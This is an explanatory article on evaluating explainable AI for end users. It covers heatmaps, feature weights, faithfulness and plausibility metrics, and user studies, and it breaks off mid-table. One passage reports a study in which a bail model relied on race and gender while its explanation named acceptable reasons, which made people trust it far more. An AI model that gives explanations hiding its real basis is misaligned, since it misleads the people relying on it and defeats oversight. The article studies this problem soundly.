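# Human-centred evaluation of explainable AI: verifying decisions, ensuring safety and improving human-AI team performance

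## Explanations, the people who use them and the decisions they serve

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a branch of machine learning whose methods explain why a model gave a particular answer. The field developed because deep neural networks, the most accurate models for many tasks, compute their answers through millions of arithmetic steps that no person can follow. Researchers in human-centred evaluation, a part of this field, measure whether an explanation helps the person who has to act on the answer, such as a doctor, judge or driver.

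A predictive model is a function f that takes an input x, such as a medical scan or a loan application, and returns an output y = f(x), which may be a category, a number or a probability. An explanation is information about how f got from x to y. It comes either from the model itself, if the model is simple enough to read, or from a second algorithm that probes the model from outside. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision (such as why a bank's model rejected a particular application), from global explanations, which cover the patterns a model follows in general.

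Not every model needs explaining. People accept that machines sort letters by postal code without giving reasons, because long use has shown that they work. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the need for explanations to incompleteness, meaning that people cannot specify in advance everything they want from a system. Engineers cannot list every situation a self-driving car will meet, so no set of tests can settle whether the car is safe. A clinical model may be designed to lower cholesterol, while the doctor also cares whether the patient will keep taking the pills. Explanations are one way to reveal such gaps.

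### One brain scan, several explanations

A glioma is a tumour that arises from the brain's supporting cells, and its grade, up to the aggressive grade 4, guides treatment. Neural networks can estimate the grade from magnetic resonance images (MRI). *Assessment of the emerging role of AI in diagnosing gliomas using MRI*, a meta-analysis of 25 studies, reports a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 92% for convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, and describes clinical adoption as still at an early stage. At this accuracy some grades will be wrong, and a grade alone does not show the doctor which ones. In *Towards End-User-Centered Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh present a prototype they designed with neurosurgeons, which takes an MRI and returns the suggestion "Grade 4 glioblastoma" with a colour map as the explanation.

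That colour map is a **heatmap**, or saliency map, which colours each region of the image by how much that region mattered to the output. One way to compute it is to cover a patch of the scan, run the model again and record how far the probability of grade 4 falls, then repeat for every patch. The neurosurgeons did not find the heatmaps easy to use. One felt that the colours drew the eye to particular spots but did not show why those spots mattered. Another asked whether a red area meant central necrosis (dead tissue in the core of the tumour), noticed that a larger necrotic area elsewhere was dark, and called the maps "totally useless without text".

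**Feature weights** serve the same purpose for inputs made up of named quantities, such as a patient's age or tumour volume, by giving each quantity a number for its influence on the output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of the linear model are the weights. SHAP divides the difference between this prediction and the model's average prediction among the features, assigning each its average effect over the possible combinations of the others. Both methods also work on images, where they weight patches of the picture and the result is again a heatmap.

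Explanations can also consist of other cases. A **similar example** is the earlier scan closest to the new one by some distance measure, whatever grade the model gave it. A **typical example** is a scan that the model assigns to grade 4 with the highest probability. A **counterfactual example** is the closest case x′ for which the model gives a different answer, meaning the x′ that minimises the distance d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x). For the glioma, this might be a nearly identical scan that lacks the bright rim around the tumour and that the model places in a lower grade.

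A **rule** states conditions and a conclusion. For example, a rule for this task might be "if the tumour takes up contrast agent and has a necrotic core, then it is grade 4". A decision tree presents such rules as a branching diagram. Developers often combine forms of explanation. *Fusion-Based Brain Tumor Classification Using Deep Learning and Explainable AI* (2025), for example, pairs heatmaps with rule overlays.

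A **written rationale** gives the reasons in sentences. The neurosurgeon who dismissed the colour maps wanted this kind of explanation. A radiologist, the surgeon said, points out the significant features, combines them with medical knowledge and arrives at a best guess, and an AI should do the same. Jin and colleagues conclude that clinicians need both the location of a feature and a description of it, but existing methods usually supply only one.

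### The AI-advised decision

In all these cases the model only makes a recommendation and a person makes the final choice, which is called an AI-advised decision. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) explain in *EUCA* that the decision cannot be left to the machine alone when the stakes are high and somebody is liable for the outcome. The person has to accept or overrule the recommendation, and an explanation is useful to the extent that it helps them choose.

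Before release, a model's developer has thousands of test cases with known correct answers, weeks to study them and the ability to change the model. The neurosurgeon has one patient, little time and no correct answer for comparison. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2022) stress in *Transcending XAI Algorithm Boundaries through End-User-Inspired Design* that once a model is in use, people can rely only on their own knowledge of the subject to catch its errors.

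An end user is anyone without technical knowledge of AI who acts on a model's output, so the term covers both a neurosurgeon and a patient looking at a diabetes forecast on a phone. End users vary a great deal in how much they know about the subject of the decision. The surgeon can compare a heatmap with what they have learned from years of reading scans. One participant in the EUCA study, asked about the diabetes forecast, thought that judging the AI's reasoning would take medical training, and so would rely on its accuracy figure instead.

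Most explanation methods were not designed for either kind of user. AI experts often develop them for other AI experts, according to *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* (2023), and many users lack the knowledge to understand the explanations.

### What laypeople made of explanations

EUCA (End-User-Centered Explainable AI) is a design framework that Jin and colleagues built on interviews with 32 laypeople. They first selected eight forms of explanation from the technical literature that a reader can follow without knowing anything about AI. They added four kinds of background information: the input, the output with its certainty, the model's overall performance and its training data. In 2019 they recruited adults aged 19 to 73 around Vancouver, through online boards and posters in libraries and community centres, and excluded anyone with technical training in AI or data science.

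Each interview used one or more of four invented situations: pricing a house for sale, checking one's risk of diabetes, deciding whether to buy a self-driving car, and studying for a biology exam with a bird-recognition tool. In the first round, the interviewer showed storyboards and asked whether the participant would accept the AI's help and what explanation, if any, they would want. In the second round, the participant received the twelve forms as printed cards, picked and ranked the useful ones for each purpose, and combined them. Participants could also sketch new forms. Sessions lasted 67 minutes on average.

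| Form | What participants used it for | Where it failed them |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Comparing the AI's priorities with their own | Many read the weights as causes |
| Curve of one feature against the output | Seeing what a change would bring | It leaves out the other features |
| Map of two features against the output | The same, for pairs | Only a few could read it |
| Similar example | Checking an answer by comparison | Confusing when the examples had different outputs |
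| Typical example | Spotting possible bias | Most took it for a similar example |
| Counterfactual example | Finding ways to a better outcome; telling two birds apart | Some mixed up look-alike cases |
| Rule | Learning, reporting, talking to others | Long rules lost their clarity, short ones were too vague |
| Decision tree | Comparing alternatives | Even a tree with two features confused several people |

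Feature weights were the easiest explanations to understand, and participants chose them in 143 of 248 cases, but they also led to the most worrying mistake. One woman saw that body weight had more weight than exercise in the diabetes forecast and concluded that she should change her diet rather than go to the gym. The model had found a correlation, which is not evidence that following this plan would lower her risk.

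Jin and colleagues also wanted to know why people look at explanations at all. They took eleven possible goals from earlier research and wrote them into the storyboards, so the list did not come from the participants, who responded to it. From the responses two broad motives emerged. The more basic one was to verify the AI's answer, and it covers four of the goals:

- calibrating trust, so that it matches what the system can do
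- ensuring safety
- detecting bias
- resolving a disagreement when the AI's answer is unexpected

The other motive was personal improvement, which tended to come up once people trusted the system. It covered improving the predicted outcome (a lower risk, a higher price), learning from the AI, telling similar cases apart, communicating with family or a doctor, writing reports, and trading off several objectives. In the eleventh situation, where the AI's answer matched the user's expectation, some participants saw no reason to look further, though a few wanted an explanation to boost their confidence or to improve the outcome.

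When safety was the goal, people mainly wanted to see how the car performed in tests at night, in bad weather and when a dog or a pedestrian suddenly appeared. They were less interested in an account of a single decision. One participant asked for a formal analysis of the car's possible failures. Only the car scenario raised the safety goal, so these findings rest on one case.

The study has other limits, most of which Jin and colleagues acknowledge. The situations were fictional, and participants guessed at how they would behave. The cards held placeholder content invented by the researchers, so nobody saw the output of a real explanation algorithm, and a few people chose a card because it mentioned a feature they cared about. In 231 of 279 responses (83%), participants found that their chosen combination of cards served the purpose, but this measures satisfaction. Nobody checked whether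 the cards would have led to a better house price or a sounder judgment of the car. *Explainable AI for Daily Scenarios from End-Users' Perspective* reports that users do not naturally accept explanations in everyday applications, so it is also not safe to assume that people want them everywhere.

### Two sets of goals

In their 2022 paper, Jin and colleagues compare these needs with those of developers. Developers want to understand, debug and improve the model before release. End users use it after release, over a much longer period, and mostly to help with a decision. They want to verify that decision, ensure safety, resolve disagreements and improve their outcomes. The paper also adds a goal that was not on the list in the EUCA interviews, which is to improve joint performance, ideally beyond what either the person or the AI achieves alone. According to the paper, methods for developers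 are close to saturation, while methods for end users remain scarce.

The same heatmap can be much less useful to the surgeon than to the developer. If it highlights a label in the corner of the scan instead of the tumour, it helps both. The developer has found a bug and can clean the data and retrain the network, and the surgeon has a reason to distrust this grade. If it highlights the tumour, the developer can be somewhat reassured that the network has learned to rely on the right part of the scan. The surgeon gains much less, because a network can rely on the right part and still assign the wrong grade.

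### Three levels of evaluation

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a scheme for classifying the ways to test whether an explanation serves its purpose. It groups evaluations by who takes part and what they do.

Functionally-grounded evaluation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim call it, involves no people and uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation. A researcher might count the features in a rule, on the assumption that shorter rules are clearer, or compute how much of a heatmap falls inside the tumour. This takes little time or money. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have validated the formula or the type of model, but they also allow it for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical.

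Many such scores use two properties, which *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* defines. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output. Plausibility is how reasonable or convincing the explanation looks to people. *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) criticises plausibility as a goal for explanation methods.

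Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on simplified tasks that keep the essence of the real one, so that laypeople can take part and researchers can afford many participants. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output (correct or not) from an input and an explanation, or say how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. The EUCA card sorting is closest to this level of evaluation, since people chose among explanations but made no real decisions.

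Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with real users doing the real task it is meant to support. For example, doctors make diagnoses with the explanation's help, and the evaluation measures the quality of those diagnoses. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by another human helps with the same task. They accept a shortened version of the task when experts have little time. Such studies are slow and expensive, but they measure the benefit directly.

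Under this scheme, the evaluation should match the claim. A paper claiming to help neurosurgeons needs to include them in its evaluation, or at least run an experiment on a closely related task, while one claiming only to produce shorter rules doesn't need human participants.

It also leaves open whether results at the less demanding levels predict results at the most demanding one. To find out, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested a table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. Researchers would enter how well each method worked for each task, then look for the factors behind the pattern. The candidates they propose include the time available (a decision at the bedside versus days with a dataset) and the user's expertise. Every cell would need its own study with real users, and such studies are rare in medical imaging. *Explainable AI in Diagnostic Radiology for Neurological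 Disorders*, a systematic review, found very few papers that had asked medical experts about the clinical utility of the proposed system. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report on a more recent seminar where researchers worked on reusable experiment designs, which would at least make each cell less work to fill.

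## How explanation algorithms are usually scored, and what the scores leave out

Researchers usually test a new heatmap algorithm with a formula before, or instead of, testing it with people. Some formulas compare the heatmap with the network it should explain, and others compare it with what a person would have marked. In *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022) list twelve properties of a good explanation, including correctness (their word for faithfulness), continuity (robustness to small changes) and coherence (plausibility). They argue that researchers should evaluate them separately, because an explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

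### Deleting what the heatmap marks

The usual test of faithfulness checks whether a heatmap marks the patches of a scan that a trained network used. If it does, removing those patches should quickly change the network's answer. The researcher blanks out the hottest patch, runs the network again, records the new probability, and continues with the next hottest patch until none are left. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of the scan removed, and a heatmap with a smaller area counts as more faithful.

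Suppose the glioma network gives grade 4 a probability of 0.9, and two algorithms rank the same four patches in different orders:

| Share of the scan removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.325 |
| Heatmap B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.575 |

A metric can rank one heatmap above another without a doctor's input. This saves effort, and some researchers also see it as an advantage in itself. Nauta and colleagues cite Petsiuk and colleagues, who think that leaving people out makes the evaluation more faithful to how the network processes the image.

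However, a scan with a grey square in it is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the probability may fall because the square looks odd, not because the evidence is gone. Filling the gap with blurred tissue instead can change the curve, and sometimes which algorithm scores best. Heatmaps made by covering patches also have an advantage, because the test repeats almost the same operation.

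Haufe and colleagues argue in *XAI Needs Formal Notions of Explanation Correctness* that popular explanation methods attribute importance to features unrelated to the prediction target, and that popular faithfulness scores encourage this. Suppose a model has two inputs, x₁ = s + n and x₂ = n, where s is a signal from the tumour and n is noise from the scanner. The best model is f = x₁ − x₂, which cancels the noise and leaves s. On its own x₂ carries no information about the tumour, but deleting it changes the output, so an explanation that marks x₂ as important gets a good score. That is the right result for a developer who wants to know what the model uses, but a surgeon who takes x₂ for a sign of disease will be wrong.

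A good deletion score is also not evidence that the network's answer is right. If the network misgrades a tumour because of a label in the corner of the scan, a heatmap that marks the label is still perfectly faithful to how the network reached its answer.

### Changing the scan slightly, and scrambling the network

Two scans of the same patient taken a minute apart should not produce very different heatmaps. To measure robustness, a researcher makes many slightly altered copies x′ of the scan x, computes the explanation e for each and looks for the worst case:

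R(x) = max ‖e(x′) − e(x)‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, over all copies x′ within a small distance of x.

R is the largest change in the heatmap per unit of change in the scan, so a lower value means a more stable explanation. An algorithm that ignored the scan and coloured the same disc in the middle of every image would get 0, the best possible score. R can also give a faithful explanation a poor score, because a tiny change in a scan near the boundary between two grades can change the network's answer, and the explanation should change with it. Nauta and colleagues therefore require stability only for small variations that leave the model's response nearly the same.

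Randomisation checks, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), catch the algorithm that draws the same disc everywhere. The researcher replaces a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, then measures how similar the heatmaps are before and after. The randomised network retains nothing the original learned about tumours, so its heatmap should look different. If the two are nearly identical, the algorithm fails. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any picture without a trained network. A person inspecting such a map would probably not notice the problem, because a tumour's outline seems a sensible thing to highlight.

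Passing this check is a low bar. An algorithm that turned the network's weights into meaningless speckle would pass, because new weights would give new speckle. The check also measures something different from faithfulness scores. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed it in 2018, but *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023, revised 2025) describes them as among five methods that share a higher level of faithfulness on brain scans. A developer could therefore truthfully report a good faithfulness score for either method and leave out that it failed this check.

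### Overlap with a human annotation

Plausibility scores need a heatmap and a human explanation in the same form, such as the outline a radiologist drew around the tumour. Jin and colleagues define the score as

P = similarity(E_human, E_AI).

Researchers often measure similarity with intersection over union (IoU). They keep only the hottest pixels of the heatmap and divide the area these share with the outline by the combined area of the two regions. If the outline covers 100 pixels, the hot region covers 80, and they share 60, their combined area is 100 + 80 − 60 = 120 pixels, so IoU = 60/120 = 0.5. The score runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical regions). Jin and colleagues use a simpler variant in their experiments, the share of the highlighted features that lies inside the outline, which would be 60/80 = 75% here.

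The formula includes neither the network's answer nor the correct grade, so this heatmap scores 0.5 whether the network chose grade 4 or grade 2, and whichever of those grades is correct.

Scores based on human annotation also leave out the network's inner workings. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that the annotation is independent of the model, which may work in a way no person would expect. An explanation that accurately reports such a mechanism gets a low score. An inaccurate explanation can also score well. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the example of a text generator that learns from human-written reasons and then produces reasons for another model's decisions. Its output will sound convincing, but nothing guarantees any connection with how the model decided. They call it dangerous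 to conflate how convincing an explanation is with how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning.

A heatmap's appearance cannot show whether the network is sound or the explanation is faithful. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) sets out the possibilities. If the heatmap misses the tumour, the network may be flawed and the explanation correct, or the network may be sound and the explanation wrong. If the heatmap covers the tumour, the network may be sound and the explanation faithful, or the explanation may be hiding a flaw in the network. Anyone who judges by appearance risks losing trust in a good network or, worse, trusting a bad one.

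The same overlap calculation can measure faithfulness if the reference comes from a different source. DFKI, the German research centre that hosts the online version of the VXAI framework, treats overlap as a measure of plausibility when people drew the reference by judgment, but as a measure of fidelity to the model when researchers generated the data so that only the reference feature can determine the answer. Papers that report only "IoU with ground truth" don't make clear which of the two they measured.

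### How common the scores are

Nauta and colleagues reviewed how researchers evaluate new explanation methods. They searched twelve large computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for titles containing words that begin with "explain", "explanat" or "interpret". They found 606 papers, and 494 remained after they removed workshop papers, tutorials and the like. Of those, 361 introduced, applied or evaluated an explanation method, and 312 introduced a new one. One in three of these 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that look convincing, and one in five tested the method with users. Jin and colleagues report that 62 (34%) of the 181 papers with at least one quantitative score used plausibility, more than any other of the twelve criteria.

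These proportions cover only papers up to 2020 from twelve conferences in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, language processing, the web and data mining. None of the conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, where one would expect more user studies, and medical journals are absent. The search would miss a paper with "saliency" or "attribution" in its title but none of the search words, and the reviewers did not read appendices, where some papers report extra tests.

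Dembinsky and colleagues looked for scores that work without human participants, found them in 362 publications and sorted them into 41 groups of similar measures. Earlier reviews had listed between 10 and 90 individual scores. The review left out user studies by design, so it can show how many formulas are available but not how rarely researchers test with people. With so many scores available, researchers can fairly easily find one on which a new method does well. Different scores for the same property can also give conflicting results.

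The lowest figure for human testing, about 0.7% of papers, comes from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) started with 18,254 papers on explainable AI. They found 253 with terms suggesting that people were involved in evaluating a technique, and 128 of these reported some kind of study with people.

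The 0.7% figure is far below the one in five that Nauta and colleagues found, probably mostly because the two groups counted different things. Nauta and colleagues read papers that introduced a method at selective conferences. The Lincoln Laboratory total covers the wider literature, where many papers apply an existing method or discuss the subject without proposing anything to test. Filtering by terms also misses studies that used other words for their participants. It seems safer to treat 0.7% as a lower bound for the whole field than as the rate among new methods. Even by Nauta and colleagues' higher count, four out of five new methods were published without a user study.

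### The case against plausibility as a goal

*Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) defends plausibility as a necessary condition for every purpose of explainable AI. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) argues that an explanation has to be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful. Plausibility is also practical for developers, who can score explanations against the human annotations now available in several public datasets and optimise for that score.

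Jin and colleagues think the field should stop using plausibility to select or optimise explanation algorithms. They note that one of the main purposes of an explanation is to expose the mistakes AI models make and the biases and shortcuts they learn. The plausibility formula has no term for any of these, so a high score does not show that an explanation exposes them.

Jin and colleagues' next premise is that when a colleague explains a decision, people assume that the reasons given played a part in it and that good reasons tend to go with good decisions. Neither assumption is guaranteed to hold for a heatmap. A faithfulness test can check the first, but the second fails whenever a plausible explanation accompanies a wrong answer, which they call a misleading explanation. The other combinations are much less harmful. An implausible explanation of a wrong answer is a useful warning, and an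 implausible explanation of a right answer mostly just wastes some of the user's time.

Misleading explanations matter only if people act on them. To test whether they do, Jin and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 MRIs and graded the tumour as high or low. The surgeons gave a first judgment, saw the AI's grade with a heatmap and then made a final decision. They also rated from 0 to 10 how closely the coloured area matched their clinical judgment. The average rating was 6.45 in the 649 decisions that agreed with the AI and 3.82 in the 95 that did not. The difference remained after adjustment for how easy each scan was.

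The evidence is suggestive but indirect. With only two grades to choose from, a surgeon can agree with the AI without having been influenced by it, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge. A surgeon who already thinks the tumour is high-grade may also find a heatmap more plausible because the AI gave the same grade, in which case agreement would be raising the plausibility rating rather than resulting from it.

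The argument also depends on plausibility being no higher for correct predictions than for incorrect ones. If it were much higher, choosing the most plausible algorithm might help people tell the two apart. Jin and colleagues found no significant difference in plausibility between correct and incorrect predictions in two imaging tasks, grading brain tumours and classifying knee lesions. But on the brain task, another statistic, the verifiability score, showed a weak to moderate link, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4, so "unrelated" is a little too strong, at least for that task.

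In their example, a model is right 90% of the time, and switching to a more plausible explanation algorithm makes doctors accept the model's answers in an additional 5% of cases. On the premise that plausibility is unrelated to correctness, 10% of these additional acceptances are wrong, so doctors accept a wrong answer in an extra 0.5% of all cases.

This shows that misleading explanations become more frequent, but not that patients are worse off. In 1,000 cases, the doctors accept 50 more answers, of which 45 are right and 5 wrong. If they would otherwise have decided those 50 cases themselves and been right 80% of the time, they would have made 10 errors, so the more plausible explanations halve the errors. If they would have been right 96% of the time, the errors rise from 2 to 5. The effect depends on whether the doctor or the model is better at the task. Jin and colleagues accept that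 a better model can improve doctors' decisions in this way, but they object that the explanation contributes nothing, because following the model blindly would do at least as well. They prove that plausibility unrelated to correctness can never make the doctor and model together perform better than the better of the two alone.

They also looked for the effect in data by training five networks to grade brain tumours, with an average accuracy of 89%. They then used 16 heatmap algorithms to explain the networks' 370 predictions on 74 test scans. A heatmap counted as misleading if its plausibility exceeded the probability the network gave to the correct grade by more than a set margin. Across the algorithms, average plausibility had a strong positive rank correlation with the percentage of misleading heatmaps.

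This result follows partly from the definition. Since the networks and their errors stayed the same, an algorithm that makes all heatmaps more plausible will make more of the heatmaps for wrong predictions count as plausible. The result still matters to anyone choosing between algorithms, because the usual way of choosing has a drawback that the plausibility score does not measure. Jin and colleagues also note as a limitation that the 16 algorithms differed in faithfulness. The five with similarly high faithfulness showed the same tendency, but five are too few for a statistical test.

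### Plausibility, understanding and faithfulness

Jin and colleagues argue that plausible features are sufficient for people to understand an explanation, but not necessary. Their example is a classifier that tells bees from flies. If the highlighted region matches nothing a person would look for, the viewer cannot work out what feature it stands for or how it leads to the answer. Highlighting a feature that people use themselves solves the problem, because the viewer can supply the missing steps. Keeping the odd region and adding a line of text that names the feature also solves it, but a developer who optimises for overlap may never try this.

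The neurosurgeon who wanted text with the colour maps would presumably agree. But the example of the bees and flies only partly answers the defenders of plausibility. It works against overlap scores, since adding text changes neither the region nor its overlap. A defender who uses "plausible" in the wider sense of "makes sense to the reader" could reply that the text helped because it made the explanation more plausible. The example is also only an illustration, and nobody measured how well viewers understood it.

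A heatmap's overlap with the radiologist's outline measures its plausibility and cannot stand in for a faithfulness test. Jin and colleagues claim that plausibility and faithfulness are independent once the explanation is given. The overlap of a finished heatmap is fixed, but whether the heatmap is faithful depends on what happened inside the network, which cannot be determined from the outline. This claim is only about a given heatmap. Across many networks, faithful heatmaps may well tend to be plausible, because a well-trained network often relies on the tumour.

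Jin and colleagues consider it legitimate to pursue plausible features when developers train the network itself to rely on the tumour and not on the corner label, an approach known as "right for the right reasons". The heatmaps then become more plausible because the network has improved. Picking a different heatmap algorithm for the same network can raise the plausibility score just as much without improving the network. The ranking of algorithms may also not carry over to another network. Across twelve algorithms, they found only a moderate correlation between average plausibility on the brain task and on the knee task.

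They also dispute the claim that plausible explanations build trust. They argue that lasting trust in a system comes from being able to predict when it will fail. An explanation that makes every answer look good removes the cues people need to predict failures, and users who discover the errors later may stop trusting the system altogether. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, describe the same danger as the "white box paradox", in which showing people how a model works leads them to rely on it too much.

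### Whether the scores predict benefit to people

All of this would matter less if algorithms with good scores helped people more. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores*. In their study, 320 laypeople and 11 experts judged whether an AI had labelled photographs correctly. They saw each photograph with the AI's label and, depending on the group, a heatmap or the most similar training images. Some photographs showed everyday objects and others showed breeds of dog, which are harder to tell apart.

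Overall, the heatmaps helped no more than the similar images did. On the dog images they were harmful, as people and AI together performed worse than the AI alone. The automatic scores, which measured how well each heatmap located the object, correlated poorly with how well people performed. This makes sense because a heatmap can score well by covering the dog, which doesn't help someone who can already see the dog and is trying to tell two similar terriers apart.

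That study used only overlap scores, so it leaves open whether deletion tests do better. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with 1,150 participants and three scenarios, using a prediction task rather than a real decision. The usefulness of the heatmaps varied widely between scenarios, and faithfulness scores were a poor guide to it. Together, the two studies cover the most popular kinds of score, but only for heatmaps of photographs. Rules, counterfactual examples and medical images would need separate experiments.

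The variation between scenarios fits the point in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues) that people use explanations in different settings, such as debugging a model and supporting a decision. A deletion score is probably more informative for a developer than for a neurosurgeon. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues) observes that explanations rarely influence real workflows and that people often generate them and then discard them.

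In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) argue against dropping the formulas and testing only with users. They divide an explanation system into the algorithm that generates the information, the chart or text that presents it and the way the system communicates with its user. They consider user studies invaluable for judging presentation and delivery, but think the algorithm needs its own validation, mostly by computation. Small changes in settings can also produce thousands of variants of an explanation, far more than anyone could test with people. Several researchers cited by Nauta and colleagues warn that user studies favour simple explanations that match what participants expected, which brings back the problem with plausibility.

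Algorithmic tests seem useful, provided that nobody mistakes a good score for evidence that an explanation helps people. If a study finds that surgeons do no better with a new heatmap than without it, that result alone cannot show whether the algorithm marked the wrong regions or the surgeons could not interpret the colours. Deletion and randomisation tests on the same heatmaps would help the researchers decide whether to replace the algorithm or redesign the display.

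## Testing with people: ratings, prediction tasks and real decisions

Researchers can test an explanation by asking participants what they think of it, having them predict the model's output, or measuring the decisions they make with its help. Decisions are the most expensive of these to measure. Researchers can reasonably rely on opinions or predictions alone only if the explanations that do well on those tests also lead to better decisions.

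### Ratings of satisfaction and trust

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire that other researchers reuse. The paper defines satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Participants rate statements about the explanation, for example that it has enough detail, seems complete, or lets them judge when to trust the software.

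Hoffman and colleagues drafted nine statements for a rating scale and asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable AI researchers whether each was essential, useful or unnecessary. They dropped one statement, about irrelevant details, that many found confusing. The scale's Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how strongly answers to the different statements correlate, was 0.86 out of a maximum of 1. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large but, with so few raters, only marginally significant.

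The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some false statements, so readers had a fair chance of noticing that something was wrong. An explanation that misrepresents the model but reads well is harder to spot and can still win people's trust. Lakkaraju and Bastani built a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions, and gave some participants an explanation that named acceptable reasons instead, such as earlier jail terms. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports that people trusted this model almost ten times more when the explanation hid the bias than when it revealed it.

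Trust questionnaires have a related problem. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) combines the satisfaction scale with a separate questionnaire that has one set of statements about trust and another about distrust. The two sets had alphas of 0.73 and 0.68 and correlated at −0.6, so distrust was not simply the absence of trust, and a single question would not have captured both. But even a perfectly consistent questionnaire only measures how much people trust the model, and whether more trust is desirable depends on how often the model is right.

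Hoffman and colleagues treat satisfaction as only one step towards better performance. They hypothesise that good and satisfying explanations give users an accurate picture of the system, which leads to appropriate trust and better performance, and they recommend measuring each link separately. Participants in the 2025 seminar that Stumpf and colleagues report on similarly suggest asking people how well they think they understand a model and also testing how well they actually do, because someone who overestimates their understanding may use the system where they should not.

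### Predicting the model's output

The usual test of understanding is a prediction task. Simulatability is how well a person who has seen explanations can predict the model's outputs, and the contribution of the explanations is the gain over seeing the same cases without them:

gain = P(guess = f(x), with explanations) − P(guess = f(x), without explanations).

This formula does not include the correct answer, so if the glioma network misclassifies a grade 4 tumour as grade 2, a participant succeeds by predicting grade 2.

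Prediction tasks are easy to design badly. LIME's output includes the model's predicted probability, so participants who see a LIME explanation of the case they are asked about can read off the answer. If the model is nearly always right, participants can also do well by giving the correct answer and ignoring the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by testing people on new cases, chosen so that the model was wrong in half of them.

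Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics: LIME, rules, similar examples, a series of edits to the input that changes the model's answer, and a combination of all four. One model judged whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and the other judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

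In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the model's output for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input and the model's output and predicted the output for an altered version of that input, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

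Before seeing explanations, students predicted the output correctly in 63% of the film cases and 71% of the income cases. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20). Showing students similar examples raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by 9.5 points (interval 1 to 18). No other change was statistically distinguishable from zero. Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons in their two main analyses. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would be expected to reach significance by chance even if no explanation had any effect, so the two positive results need replication.

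The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system reached its answer. The combined explanation was among the highest rated, but it improved predictions on the income data by only 0.3 points. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct prediction. Hase and Bansal point out that this does not prove that ratings and benefit are unrelated. The study was too small to rule out a modest link.

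In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues object that every student in this study worked first without explanations and then with them. Practice from studying the same examples twice may improve predictions on its own. This makes the gain from LIME less certain but the many near-zero results more convincing, because practice should have raised those too.

Colin and colleagues therefore gave each participant only one condition. They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers do short tasks for pay. Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without explanations, and repeated this twice with other images. Each group's study images came with one of six kinds of heatmap, no heatmap, or a heatmap that marked eye-catching regions without using the model. The last group controlled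 for the possibility that any colourful picture makes people look more carefully.

Colin and colleagues divided the accuracy of each group by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, so a result above 1 means that the heatmaps helped:

| Task | Best heatmap | Heatmap made without the model |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves, with a model that relied on the background | 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves from two plant families | 1.13 | 1.02 |
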